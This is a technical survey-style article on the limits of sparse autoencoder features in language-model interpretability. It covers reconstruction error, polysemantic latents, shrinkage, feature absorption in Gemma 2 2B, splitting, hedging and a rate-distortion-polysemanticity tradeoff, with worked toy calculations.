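# Reconstruction error and polysemanticity as limits on what sparse autoencoder features show about a model

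## What sparse autoencoder features are and the two ways they fall short

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that state into parts a person can understand. It rewrites the state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers then look at the texts for which each direction is used and label the direction accordingly, for example "Arabic script" or "the Golden Gate Bridge". The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal workings produce its outputs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the method to decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning, which began before language models.

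The sum misses part of the model's state, and many of the directions respond to several unrelated things. Without these two problems, a researcher could read off what the model represents at any moment.

### Neurons, features and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes one vector of numbers per token, called an activation. Much work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) studies the residual stream, the vector that each layer of a transformer (the standard design for language models) reads from and adds to. This vector has a few hundred entries in a small model and several thousand in a larger one.

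It is hard to interpret an activation by checking what makes each neuron fire, because neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. A unit that responds to only one concept is called monosemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a polysemantic neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A well-known neuron in a vision model responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

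The usual explanation is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues developed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Features are the properties a model represents, and there may be far more of them than a layer has dimensions. A 512-dimensional space has at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions but many more that are nearly perpendicular, so the model can still represent every feature with its own direction if the directions overlap a little. This overlap causes interference, which means that a readout of one feature picks up traces of the others.

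A model can store more features than it has dimensions with little error if each feature is rarely present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two on-off features are stored in a single number, the first minus the second. The number is +1 when only the first is present, −1 when only the second is, and 0 when neither or both are. A decoder that can treat positive and negative values separately is wrong only when both are present. If each feature independently appears on 1% of tokens, both appear on one token in 10,000, and this decoder recovers about 99% of the variance of each. A purely linear readout recovers half, however rare the features are.

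On this account, a neuron responds to several features because it takes part in many feature directions, and finding those directions would separate the features. But a polysemantic neuron does not necessarily imply superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two perpendicular feature directions are turned 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the directions don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues trained models so sparse that only one neuron could fire at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons.

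They explain this with a calculation for one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features (A, B, C and D), each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts the token after A perfectly and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. So a model may lump concepts together because doing so lowers its loss, and no dictionary of directions can separate concepts that the model does not separate at that point.

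### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two halves. Write x for an activation with d entries and z for a vector with m entries, where m is much larger than d. The encoder computes z from x, and the decoder builds a reconstruction x̂ from z:

z = σ(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here E and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is an activation function that sets most entries of z to zero. Each entry of z is one latent. Its row in E, the encoder direction, determines when it fires, and its column in D, the decoder direction, is what it then adds to the reconstruction. The columns of D form the dictionary, and the number of columns, m, is the dictionary's width.

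Training adjusts all of this to minimize, on average over a great many activations,

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalizes many or large nonzero entries in z, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) describes the two objectives as in tension because, for a given training method and width, greater sparsity typically makes the reconstruction less accurate.

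Three versions of σ dominate the literature. The early SAEs used ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and passes positive ones unchanged, together with an L1 penalty, where S(z) is the sum of the entries. This penalty charges for size as well as for number. Suppose a single latent ought to take the value a. Minimizing (a − z)² + λz gives z = a − λ/2, so with λ = 1 a latent that should read 5 settles at 4.5. Researchers call this shrinkage, and it puts some error into the reconstruction even where the dictionary has exactly the right direction. (The L1 penalty also has a loophole: the SAE can halve every latent and double every decoder direction, and pay less for the same output. Training therefore has to fix the lengths of the decoder directions or weight the penalty by them.)

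In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues dropped the penalty and used TopK, which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold θ, leaves values above θ unchanged and sets those below it to zero. They paired it with a penalty on only the number of active latents. Suppose three latents have values of 5, 0.4 and −0.2 before σ, and only the 5 reflects something real. ReLU lets the spurious 0.4 through. Lowering every offset by 0.4 would remove it, but would also reduce the 5 to 4.6. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5, or TopK with k = 1, returns 5, 0, 0.

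These changes improve the tradeoff between sparsity and accuracy, but they don't change what the SAE is trained to do. No term in the loss depends on meaning or on what the model later does with the activation.

Many papers call the units of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) "features", which assumes the disputed point that these units match properties the model itself represents. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes "network features", the unknown directions from which the model composes its activations, from "dictionary features", the directions the SAE learns. Cunningham and colleagues hoped for a dictionary in which every network feature has a close match. Gao and colleagues call the SAE's units "latents", which is clearer because it leaves "feature" free for a property that the model itself represents,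 whether or not any latent matches it.

### The early results

The two founding papers appeared within weeks of each other in the autumn of 2023. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on 8 billion activations from a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. They found latents for Arabic script, DNA sequences and Hebrew that no single neuron resembled, and when they forced such a latent to a high value, the model produced matching text. They hoped that a good decomposition would let researchers monitor a network for particular features, change its behavior predictably, and show that the network was using a given property to produce a given output. Cunningham and colleagues worked with the small open models Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They found latents easier to describe in words than neurons or the directions that older statistical methods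 produce, though the advantage shrank in later layers. They concluded that a scalable method that needs no labels can resolve superposition.

Bricken and colleagues were more cautious than their paper's title suggests. They did not believe their latents were completely monosemantic, and they took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

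It was unclear whether sparse autoencoders would work on a large model until Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained three dictionaries, of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through the model. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the SAE had been trained only on text. Others responded to security holes in code or to deception. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations.

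The paper says it probably fell "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features, even though about 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. It also describes the training loss as only a proxy for the real goal, interpretability.

### Reconstruction error

A figure like 65% needs some unpacking. The reconstruction error is the vector that remains when one subtracts the SAE's output from the activation:

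e = x − x̂

Researchers usually report its size as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). This is the mean squared error divided by the error of a trivial guess, namely the average activation μ every time:

FVU = mean of ‖x − x̂‖² / mean of ‖x − μ‖²

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than predicting the mean activation. FVU means little without L0, the average number of nonzero latents per token, because an SAE can lower its error by using more latents.

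For example, suppose the average activation is zero and the SAE reconstructs the activation (10, 2, 1) as (9.5, 1.5, 0). The error is (0.5, 0.5, 1). Its squared length is 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.5, compared with 100 + 4 + 1 = 105 for the activation. The SAE has explained 98.6% of the variance, but it has also deleted the third coordinate. Any later layer that reads that coordinate now receives zero instead of one, and if that layer multiplies its input by 50, the loss downstream is large.

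FVU weights each part of an activation by its size, while the rest of the model weights it according to learned parameters, so the two weightings can differ. The gap is much wider at the lower bound for Claude 3 Sonnet than in the toy case, because 35% of 105 is about 37, and the second and third coordinates together account for only 5.

The reconstruction error matters mainly because it is not random noise. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that a linear map from the activation predicts a good part of the error, so the error has structure that the dictionary did not capture.

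### Latents with more than one meaning

The other shortfall is in the part that the SAE does reconstruct. A latent might fire on 1,000 tokens in a sample of text, 700 in bread recipes and 300 in marine insurance contracts. A researcher who looked at the 20 strongest examples, saw flour and yeast in all of them, and labeled the latent "baking" would miss the insurance contracts.

Relying on that label will lead to several kinds of mistakes. A monitor that flags baking whenever the latent fires will be wrong 30% of the time. Switching the latent off to remove baking from the model's output may also damage what the model writes about shipping claims. Worse, a researcher who finds "baking" active while the model answers a question about a sunken cargo may start trying to explain why baking is involved.

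Renaming the latent "bread or marine insurance" would fix the monitor's record but would not settle what the latent is. The SAE may have merged two features that are separate in the model, or the model may have a single feature that covers both and that nobody has recognized, perhaps one related to listing quantities.

The strongest examples are a poor guide in real cases too. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic to anyone who checks only the top examples, so they sampled across the whole range of firing strengths. For example, Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic latent fires. That share is 98% when the latent fires strongly, but only 25% when it barely fires. They suggest that patterns like this may arise when a latent's direction is at a slight angle to the feature it should represent. Language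 models can now write and test descriptions of latents automatically, but the scores have the same problem if the sample overrepresents strong examples.

Fixing one shortfall does not fix the other. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible activation, but it would reveal nothing about the model. A dictionary of only ten flawless latents would leave nearly everything in the reconstruction error.

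### Four claims about a latent

How much damage the two shortfalls do depends on what a researcher wants to conclude. Suppose a latent fires on French text. On the strength of that, someone might claim any of the following, in rising order of ambition:

1. The activation carries the concept: some decoder can tell from it that the text is French.
2. The latent matches a feature: the model itself represents "French" along that direction.
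3. The model uses the feature: what it does depends on it.
4. The feature explains the behavior: the model replied in French because of it, and the account correctly predicts cases that nobody used in drawing it up.

Shi and colleagues grade such claims more finely, on six levels. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They distinguish between recovering the right structure, describing it, showing that the model computes with it, and putting it to practical use. Both groups warn that evidence for one kind of claim does not automatically support another.

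The safest conclusion to draw from a latent that fires for a concept is that the activation carries that concept. The encoder computes its latents from the activation alone, so if the latents reveal that a text is French, the activation must have contained that information. This holds even for a polysemantic latent, as long as its firing makes French more likely. But when a "French" latent doesn't fire, that is weak evidence that French is absent. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that a reconstruction holds strictly less information than the original, so a concept may be entirely in the error. It may also be in other latents, since a more specific latent can fire in place of a general one in some cases (absorption), or several narrow latents can each cover part of the concept (splitting).

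Polysemanticity is the main reason to doubt that a latent matches a feature. A latent that fires on both French and chess notation may point between two of the model's directions without matching either. Reconstruction error means that some features may have no latent at all, so a list of latents can't be treated as a complete inventory of what the model represents. It doesn't undermine a good match between a latent and a feature.

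To show that the model uses a feature, researchers intervene: they change the latent and watch the output. Reconstruction error can spoil this test. Return to the activation (10, 2, 1) with its reconstruction (9.5, 1.5, 0), and suppose one latent contributes (0, 1.5, 0). Switching it off and handing the model the edited reconstruction gives (9.5, 0, 0). That removes the latent's contribution, but it also wipes out the third coordinate and trims the first, and the output may change for either of those reasons. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe the remedy, which is to add the error back:

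x′ = x + D(z′ − z)

where z′ is the edited set of latents. The result is (10, 0.5, 1), and only the latent's own contribution has gone. No such arithmetic exists for polysemanticity. If the latent stands for French and chess, the edit moves both, and the measured effect belongs to the bundle.

Even a clean edit can mislead about the mechanism. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from Makelov and colleagues (2024) in which the edited direction had two parts. The first tracked the concept but had no connection to the output, and the second could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit carried the signal from the first part to the second and changed the model's answer through a route the model had not been using.

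Both shortfalls can make an explanation of a model's behavior wrong. The explanation needs correct labels, because a causal chain that runs through "baking" is false if the latent was responding to insurance. It also needs the latents to include everything that mattered to the behavior. If the model's answer depended on the third coordinate, an explanation written only in terms of latents would have to attribute the answer to the other two.

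## Theory of what the training objective rewards

A latent can be misleading even when training fully minimizes the loss, because a dictionary that matches the model's features exactly may have a higher loss than one that doesn't. Researchers show this in small artificial cases where they choose the features, so they can compare the loss of the correct dictionary with that of a wrong one. When the wrong dictionary has the lower loss, more data and better optimization only make an SAE more likely to learn it.

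### Shrinkage

As the earlier one-latent example showed, the L1 penalty lowers a latent's value by λ/2 even when the dictionary is correct. The same is true for any number of latents if the decoder columns are orthonormal (perpendicular and of length 1), because the loss then splits into a separate problem for each latent. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the general solution, in which every latent moves toward zero by the same amount and any latent smaller than that amount becomes zero.

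Weak features therefore lose the largest share of their value. With λ = 1, an activation that should be 5 loses a tenth, one that should be 0.6 loses five sixths, and one that should be 0.4 becomes zero. Each active latent adds λ²/4 to the squared error, so 50 of them add 12.5. This part of the error is made up of small amounts of directions already in the dictionary. TopK and JumpReLU avoid it because neither penalizes the size of a latent's activation.

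Superposition also shrinks latents, through a different mechanism. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2025) derives the best SAE for features that overlap in simple arrangements, such as pairs that point in opposite directions. This SAE computes each latent by projecting the activation onto that feature's direction. Suppose two opposite features have values of 1 and 0.4. The activation is their difference, 0.6, and the two latents are 0.6 and 0. The first latent understates the stronger feature and the second misses the weaker one entirely, but the reconstruction is exactly 0.6, so the reconstruction error doesn't reveal either mistake.

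### Absorption

Unlike shrinkage, which changes how strongly a latent fires, absorption changes which tokens it fires on. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) derive absorption for features that form a hierarchy. For example, the parent feature could be "starts with S" and the child feature "the word *short*", which never occurs without the parent. Let w1 and w2 be perpendicular unit vectors for the parent and the child, and let each feature have the value 1 when it is present. The activation is then w1 with probability p10 (parent alone), w1 + w2 with probability p11 (both), and zero otherwise.

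Now consider a family of SAEs with two ReLU latents and no offsets, where δ is a number from 0 to 1:

encoder rows: w1 − δw2 and w2

decoder columns: w1 and w2 + δw1

At δ = 0, this is the correct dictionary. As δ rises, the child's column contains more of the parent's direction, and the parent's latent fires less when the child is present.

When the parent occurs alone, its latent reads 1, the child's reads 0, and the output is w1. When both occur, the parent's latent reads (w1 − δw2)·(w1 + w2) = 1 − δ and the child's reads 1. The output is

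(1 − δ)w1 + (w2 + δw1) = w1 + w2

so the reconstruction is exact for every δ. The average L1 penalty, however, is

p10 + p11(2 − δ)

With p10 = 0.3 and p11 = 0.1, it falls from 0.50 at δ = 0 to 0.40 at δ = 1, where the parent's latent never activates when the child is present. No term in the loss increases with δ.

Some of this saving comes from the L1 penalty's loophole for long columns, since the child's column has length √(1 + δ²). To close it, divide the column by its length and multiply the latent by the same number. The penalty becomes

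p10 + p11(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²))

which still falls all the way to δ = 1, where it is about 0.44. Absorption still pays, though a bit less. It also pays under a penalty on the number of active latents, but only once it is complete: both latents fire on "short" for every δ below 1, and only one fires at δ = 1. In a TopK SAE, that frees a slot for something else.

In the fully absorbed dictionary, the parent's latent has exactly the right column, w1, but fires on the wrong set of tokens, while the child's latent fires on exactly the right tokens but has a column that points halfway between the two features. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* argues more generally that recovering a feature's direction does not imply recovering its pattern of firing, or vice versa. A researcher who checks only one of them can therefore miss an error in the other.

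The derivation compares SAEs within one family, so, as Shi and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the best SAE overall absorbs features. Other theoretical work partly closes this gap. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) cites a proof that the global optimum merges nested features when there are only two. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that hierarchies create absorbing solutions that are partial minima, meaning that adjusting the encoder alone or the decoder alone can't improve them.

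### Absorption in Gemma 2 2B

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They used SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a large collection that Google DeepMind has published for the model. They chose spelling as the test because anyone can check a word's first letter. For each letter, they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that predicts from the activation whether a word starts with that letter, and looked for the latent that best matched the probe.

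In one layer-3 dictionary, with 59 latents active on an average token, latent 6510 appears to detect tokens that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of cases it catches, is 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short", where latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Latent 1085's column has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction (1 would mean the same direction and 0 perpendicular), about a fifth of the S latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much "starts with S" as the S latent would have.

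To check that the model uses this component, the team switched off each latent in turn, adding back the reconstruction error so that nothing else changed. They measured how far the model's score for the letter S exceeded its average score for the other letters. Switching off the "short" latent cut this margin by more than 6, while switching off any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. When they removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. For this word, the information about the first letter passes through a latent that anyone would label "short". Someone tracing how the model spells would see no activity in the S latent and could conclude that the model wasn't using the first letter.

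To estimate how common this is, the team took the words that the probe got right but for which every latent for the letter was inactive. They counted a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect on the answer led by a clear margin and pointed slightly along the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe got right. Average rates reached about 0.35, and were higher in wider and sparser SAEs. The derivation predicts this pattern, since a wider dictionary has room for more child latents and a stricter sparsity setting increases the benefit of having one fewer active latent. The team found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

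The absorption rate of 0.35 may be too low or too high. Chanin and colleagues consider it an underestimate because the measure misses words where several latents share the absorbed direction, or where the letter's latent fires weakly instead of going silent. Shi and colleagues object that the measure depends on three thresholds set by hand and that nobody has estimated how often it gives false positives. It also stops working at layer 18, by which point the model has moved the letter information to the position where it will answer. All the rates are for first letters, and absorption may be unusually common in spelling because every word has a first letter and SAEs learn many latents for individual words, each of which can absorb the first-letter direction.

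### Splitting

A wide dictionary can also split one latent into several, which is often harmless. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found a latent for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with a capital "L". Someone who wants to detect the letter can use both, and the distinction may be useful.

A wider dictionary doesn't necessarily reveal finer features of the model, even when it has a lower loss. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) constructed a case where it doesn't in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. Their data form two round clouds in a 100-dimensional space, so the only fact to discover about a point is which cloud it came from. Yet a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents has a lower total loss than the best dictionary of two. Shi and colleagues report that this holds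 for every penalty weight Makelov and colleagues tried up to about 7. Overfitting doesn't explain the result, because the construction doesn't depend on the sample and the comparison holds with unlimited data.

The reconstruction term penalizes all unexplained variation, including variation that means nothing. If activations form clouds with a variance of 1 in each of 100 directions, a typical point lies at a squared distance of about 100 from the center of its cloud. A dictionary that records only which cloud a point belongs to leaves all of that as error, while extra latents can each remove some of it. This scatter is part of the activation, which an SAE is supposed to reconstruct. The number of latents therefore measures how much variation there is to fit, and researchers can't treat it as a count of concepts.

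Makelov and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. They studied sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In such sentences, the name to be predicted comes either first or second. The SAEs split this binary property across at least ten latents, each of which fired on a small set of sentences with no obvious theme. The same SAEs also showed the opposite problem, which the team calls occlusion. When two properties both mattered to the task, the SAEs tended to learn only the one with the larger magnitude, even when the difference was slight. This is unsurprising because the squared error rewards capturing properties with large magnitudes.

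Splitting also reduces the L1 penalty when a feature occupies a plane instead of a line. Suppose the activation can point anywhere in the plane, and the dictionary has one column along each axis. A vector of length 1 at 45 degrees then has a penalty of 0.71 + 0.71, or about 1.41. Adding a column in the vector's direction reduces the penalty to 1, and the same is true for a vector at any other angle between the axes. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* uses this kind of reasoning to argue that the true axes aren't even a local minimum once the dictionary has spare columns.

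It is less clear how much of the splitting in real dictionaries comes from their width. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) tracked how well SAEs recovered parent features such as "begins with a". Recovery got worse as the SAEs grew, as expected if features were splitting, and then improved again at the largest sizes. But the dip disappeared when the researchers matched the sparsity of the smaller SAEs to that of the largest. They suggest that an overly tight sparsity constraint, more than width, causes features to split.

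### Hedging

A dictionary with too few latents has a different problem, which Chanin and others named hedging in 2025. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, a narrow SAE lowers its reconstruction error by merging correlated features into one latent, and the merging gets stronger as the dictionary gets narrower.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose a dictionary has one latent, which reads 1 exactly when feature 1 is present, and has no latent for feature 2. Let q be the probability of feature 2 when feature 1 is present, and r its probability otherwise. The decoder column that minimizes the squared error is the average activation when the latent fires minus the average when it doesn't:

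w1 + (q − r)w2

If q is 30% and r is 5%, the best column is w1 + 0.25w2. With feature 1 on 20% of tokens, this mixed column brings the mean squared error down from 0.09 to 0.08. No sparsity penalty appears anywhere in the calculation, so weakening the penalty wouldn't help. A separate latent for feature 2 would, because it would account for w2 by itself. (An SAE may also need to be allowed to fire enough latents: *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0 to keep features apart.)

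So widening a dictionary relieves hedging but, judging by the Gemma results, makes absorption more common.

### The tradeoff between sparsity, accuracy and single meanings

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, bring several of these effects under one theory. They borrow the idea of a rate from information theory, where it is the cost of sending a message. Here the rate R is the average number of active latents, and the distortion D is the mean squared reconstruction error. Their third quantity measures how far the latents are from matching single features:

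P = average over latents of (1 − c²)

where c is the latent's largest cosine similarity with any true feature, ignoring sign. A latent that matches a feature exactly contributes 0, and one that points halfway between two perpendicular features contributes 0.5. For the decoder columns in the absorption example, P is 0 at δ = 0 and 0.25 at δ = 1.

The central object is R\*(D₀, P₀), the lowest rate that any SAE of a given kind can reach with distortion of at most D₀ and polysemanticity of at most P₀. The first theorem is that lowering P₀ can't reduce R\* or the lowest distortion achievable at a given rate. This follows because every SAE that meets the stricter limit also meets the looser one, so tightening the limit can't make a better SAE available. The theorem needs no assumptions about the data, but it is quite weak, because it allows for the possibility that a stricter limit on polysemanticity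 raises neither rate nor distortion.

To say how large the cost is, Mencattini and colleagues make four assumptions:

- The true features have perpendicular directions of length 1, and each is either absent or present with the value 1.
- The SAE has no offsets.
- In an SAE whose latents all have single meanings, the encoder and decoder use the same directions. (They prove that this one loses no generality.)
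- Every latent adds a plain sum of features, with no fractional weights.

Under these assumptions, every SAE with purely monosemantic latents that reconstructs only features actually present obeys a simple law:

D + R = average number of features present

Each feature present on a token is either reconstructed, which uses one active latent, or left out, which adds 1 to the squared error. A polysemantic latent is an exception because it can reconstruct two features while counting as one active latent.

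The second theorem gives a lower bound on the rate a monosemantic SAE needs to match the best SAE with a rate of at most k. Let D∞ be the lowest distortion that any SAE can reach with a rate of at most k. Suppose that no monosemantic SAE reaches D∞ at that rate, but that some do at a higher rate, and let d be the largest distortion among those that do. Then all of them have a rate of at least the average number of features present minus d, and this is more than k. The lower bound follows from the law, since the rate is lowest where the distortion is highest. That the rate exceeds k is one of the premises, because the theorem assumes that monosemantic SAEs can't match the best one at rate k.

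In the absorption example, an average of 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.5 features are present per token. A monosemantic SAE must therefore activate an average of 0.5 latents per token to reconstruct without error, while the absorbing SAE does so with 0.4. The difference of 0.1 equals the fraction of tokens on which the two features occur together.

That dependence on features occurring together is the paper's main message. When all features and latents are simply present or absent, the squared error on a token is the number of features the SAE misses plus the number it wrongly adds. One can then work out the best dictionary from a list of which features occur together and how often. Mencattini and colleagues do this for three features and two latents. Suppose features A and B occur together on 10% of tokens, A alone on 1%, B alone on 2% and C alone on 15%, and both latents may fire at once. Their formulas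 give:

| What the two latents add | Mean squared error | Average active latents |
|---|---|---|
| B; C | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| A + B together; C | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| A + B together; B when A is absent | 0.16 | 0.12 |

The best monosemantic dictionary here is the pair B and C, but merging A and B beats it on both counts. In general, merging gives a lower error when A and B occur together (with or without C) more often than B occurs without A. The dictionary in the last row, which Mencattini and colleagues call splitting, behaves like absorption, with B as the parent and A + B as the child's column. When both latents may fire together, such a dictionary can never have a lower error than the best monosemantic one, because separate latents for A and B would recover everything it does. However, it fires fewer latents, so it can do better when only one may fire at a time.

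Mencattini and colleagues stress that merging depends on how often features occur together, for which correlation is at best a proxy. They give an example in which uncorrelated features merge, but this result may depend on their decision to leave out offsets. In the hedging calculation above, the decoder's offset absorbs the average activation, and if the features are independent then q = r and the best column is pure. Without the offset, the best column is w1 + qw2, which is mixed even for independent features. Real SAEs have offsets, so correlation may matter more in practice than the theorem suggests.

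The paper's experiments test the theory first on artificial data. The main experiment trained TopK SAEs on 20 features in a 6-dimensional space, with between 1 and 8 active latents and an adjustable penalty for mixing features. Stricter limits on mixing led to worse combinations of sparsity and reconstruction error, as predicted. Since 20 directions can't all be perpendicular in 6 dimensions, this suggests that the tradeoff holds even without the proofs' most important assumption, that feature directions are perpendicular.

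They then examined the scores that researchers use in place of P on real models, where nobody knows the true features. They argue that if one SAE is at least as sparse and as accurate as another, and better on one of the two, a valid score should rate it as no less polysemantic. They tested nine scores from SAEBench, a public benchmark, on SAEs trained on Gemma activations. Among TopK SAEs, automated interpretability, the most expensive of the nine, ordered 89% of such pairs incorrectly, and the best score, based on probing with a few latents, ordered 35% incorrectly. But the theorem compares the *best possible* SAEs under two sets of limits, so it need not hold for any two trained SAEs. A well-trained SAE can be sparser, more accurate and less polysemantic than a badly trained one, so some of the orderings counted as incorrect may be correct.

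A similar gap affects the paper's practical conclusion that reducing polysemanticity without worsening sparsity or accuracy requires different training data and can't be done by changing the architecture. This holds for an SAE that is already on the frontier. The conclusion also assumes that sparsity and accuracy are worth preserving, but a researcher who mostly wants readable latents might accept a larger error.

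### Exact reconstruction without recovery

Most of the failures described so far involve a wrong dictionary. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders*, which Fumero presented at a workshop in April 2026, shows that even a correct dictionary and a perfect reconstruction don't guarantee the right latent values. Suppose a model has three features in a plane, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and the SAE has learned all three. On some token, only the first two features are present, each with the value 1, so the activation is (1, 1). The correct latent values of 1, 1 and 0 reconstruct it exactly, but so do the incorrect values of 0, 0 and 1.41, which are sparser and have a lower L1 penalty.

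The paper's upper bound on the recovery error depends on sparsity and on how much the dictionary's columns overlap, which caused the problem in the example. The lower bound comes from instability between the encoder and decoder, and it motivates an extra training term that makes the latents more self-consistent. This term consistently improved recovery in the paper's experiments on artificial and real data. In a related result, *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* shows that the training problem has solutions with zero reconstruction loss that don't recover interpretable features at all.

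The encoder also limits what SAE features can show. A ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so there are some concepts that no single latent can detect, however long the training. Suppose a model places "cold", "warm" and "hot" in order along a line. A latent can fire for everything above a threshold or everything below one, so it can't pick out "warm" alone. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition for ReLU latents. One latent can separate a concept from everything else only if the smallest convex region around the concept doesn't touch the smallest convex region around everything else. Requiring several latents to fire together relaxes the condition (two would be enough for "warm"), but this still fails if other activations lie inside the concept's own region, as can happen for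 a parent concept with its child removed.

If every small set of dictionary columns is close to perpendicular, sparse codes are nearly unique, and the ambiguity in the (1, 1) example mostly goes away. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) report in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that a modified TopK SAE learns dictionaries that approximately meet this condition, with lower reconstruction error. However, a dictionary can determine the latent values in this way without containing the model's features.

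### From toy models to trained ones

The derivations describe solutions that would lower the loss, but a trained SAE may not learn them. Chanin and colleagues began with a small test, training an SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features. The SAE learned all four features perfectly when they occurred independently, but it showed absorption when one occurred only together with another, as the derivation predicts.

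They then relaxed the assumptions. If the parent's strength varies, a child latent with a fixed column can't always supply the right amount of the parent's direction, so the parent's latent fires weakly to make up the difference. In one example, its activation was 0.22 instead of 1, and it didn't fire when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. If 5% of the child's appearances are without the parent, the parent's latent activates at 0.67 when both are present. Real features probably vary in strength and rarely nest perfectly, so partial absorption may be the usual form. The absorption rate they measured in Gemma counts only latents that don't fire at all. Absorption also occurred in a TopK-style SAE trained on 12 features, even though it has no L1 penalty.

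*HiPACE* (2026) tested a more precise prediction. It calculated the sparsity budget at which absorbing a parent starts to give a lower loss than keeping a latent for it, then compared trained TopK SAEs with that calculation. In 12 of 16 settings, the SAEs switched at the predicted budget or one step away from it. In the other four, they kept a latent for the parent alongside latents for what remained of its children.

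Plascencia's results are harder to reconcile with the theory. He generated 64-dimensional activations from 256 features, some of them nested in pairs, and trained 200 SAEs with an L1 penalty. If the theory applied here, the SAEs should have recovered the features or merged the nested ones. None recovered the full set or contained a latent that met his definition of a merged pair. The reconstructions were nearly perfect, but the typical feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with its closest latent, and the SAEs used 10 to 28 times as large a share of their latents as the true features would have required. Doubling the training time in one setting changed almost nothing. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained in the more usual way on small random batches, also failed to recover the features or merge the nested ones. Nesting should have been the main cause of merging, but it had almost no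 effect.

These SAEs were very different from the ones researchers use on language models, though. With a width of 256, they had roughly 75 to 120 latents active at a time, more than the activation has dimensions, while the Gemma SAE with the "short" latent uses about 59 out of 16,000. At the higher density, an SAE can reconstruct an activation in many ways without finding any features, and an argument about saving one latent has little force. Plascencia also used the plain ReLU design with none of the later improvements, and doubling the width to 512 helped more than any other change he tried. His results show that an SAE can reach a low loss without either the right features or the neat errors derived in the two-feature proofs. They are weaker evidence about sparse dictionaries with thousands of latents.

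All of these tests also start from a list of true features, which we don't have for a language model. Shi and colleagues point out that whether a merged latent is an error therefore depends on whether the model itself keeps the features apart. The same question arises for the ten latents that shared the position of a name in GPT-2 small. They might be fragments of one feature, or the model might use them differently. Switching them off separately could test whether they affect the model in different ways, but Shi and colleagues found no study that had shown this.

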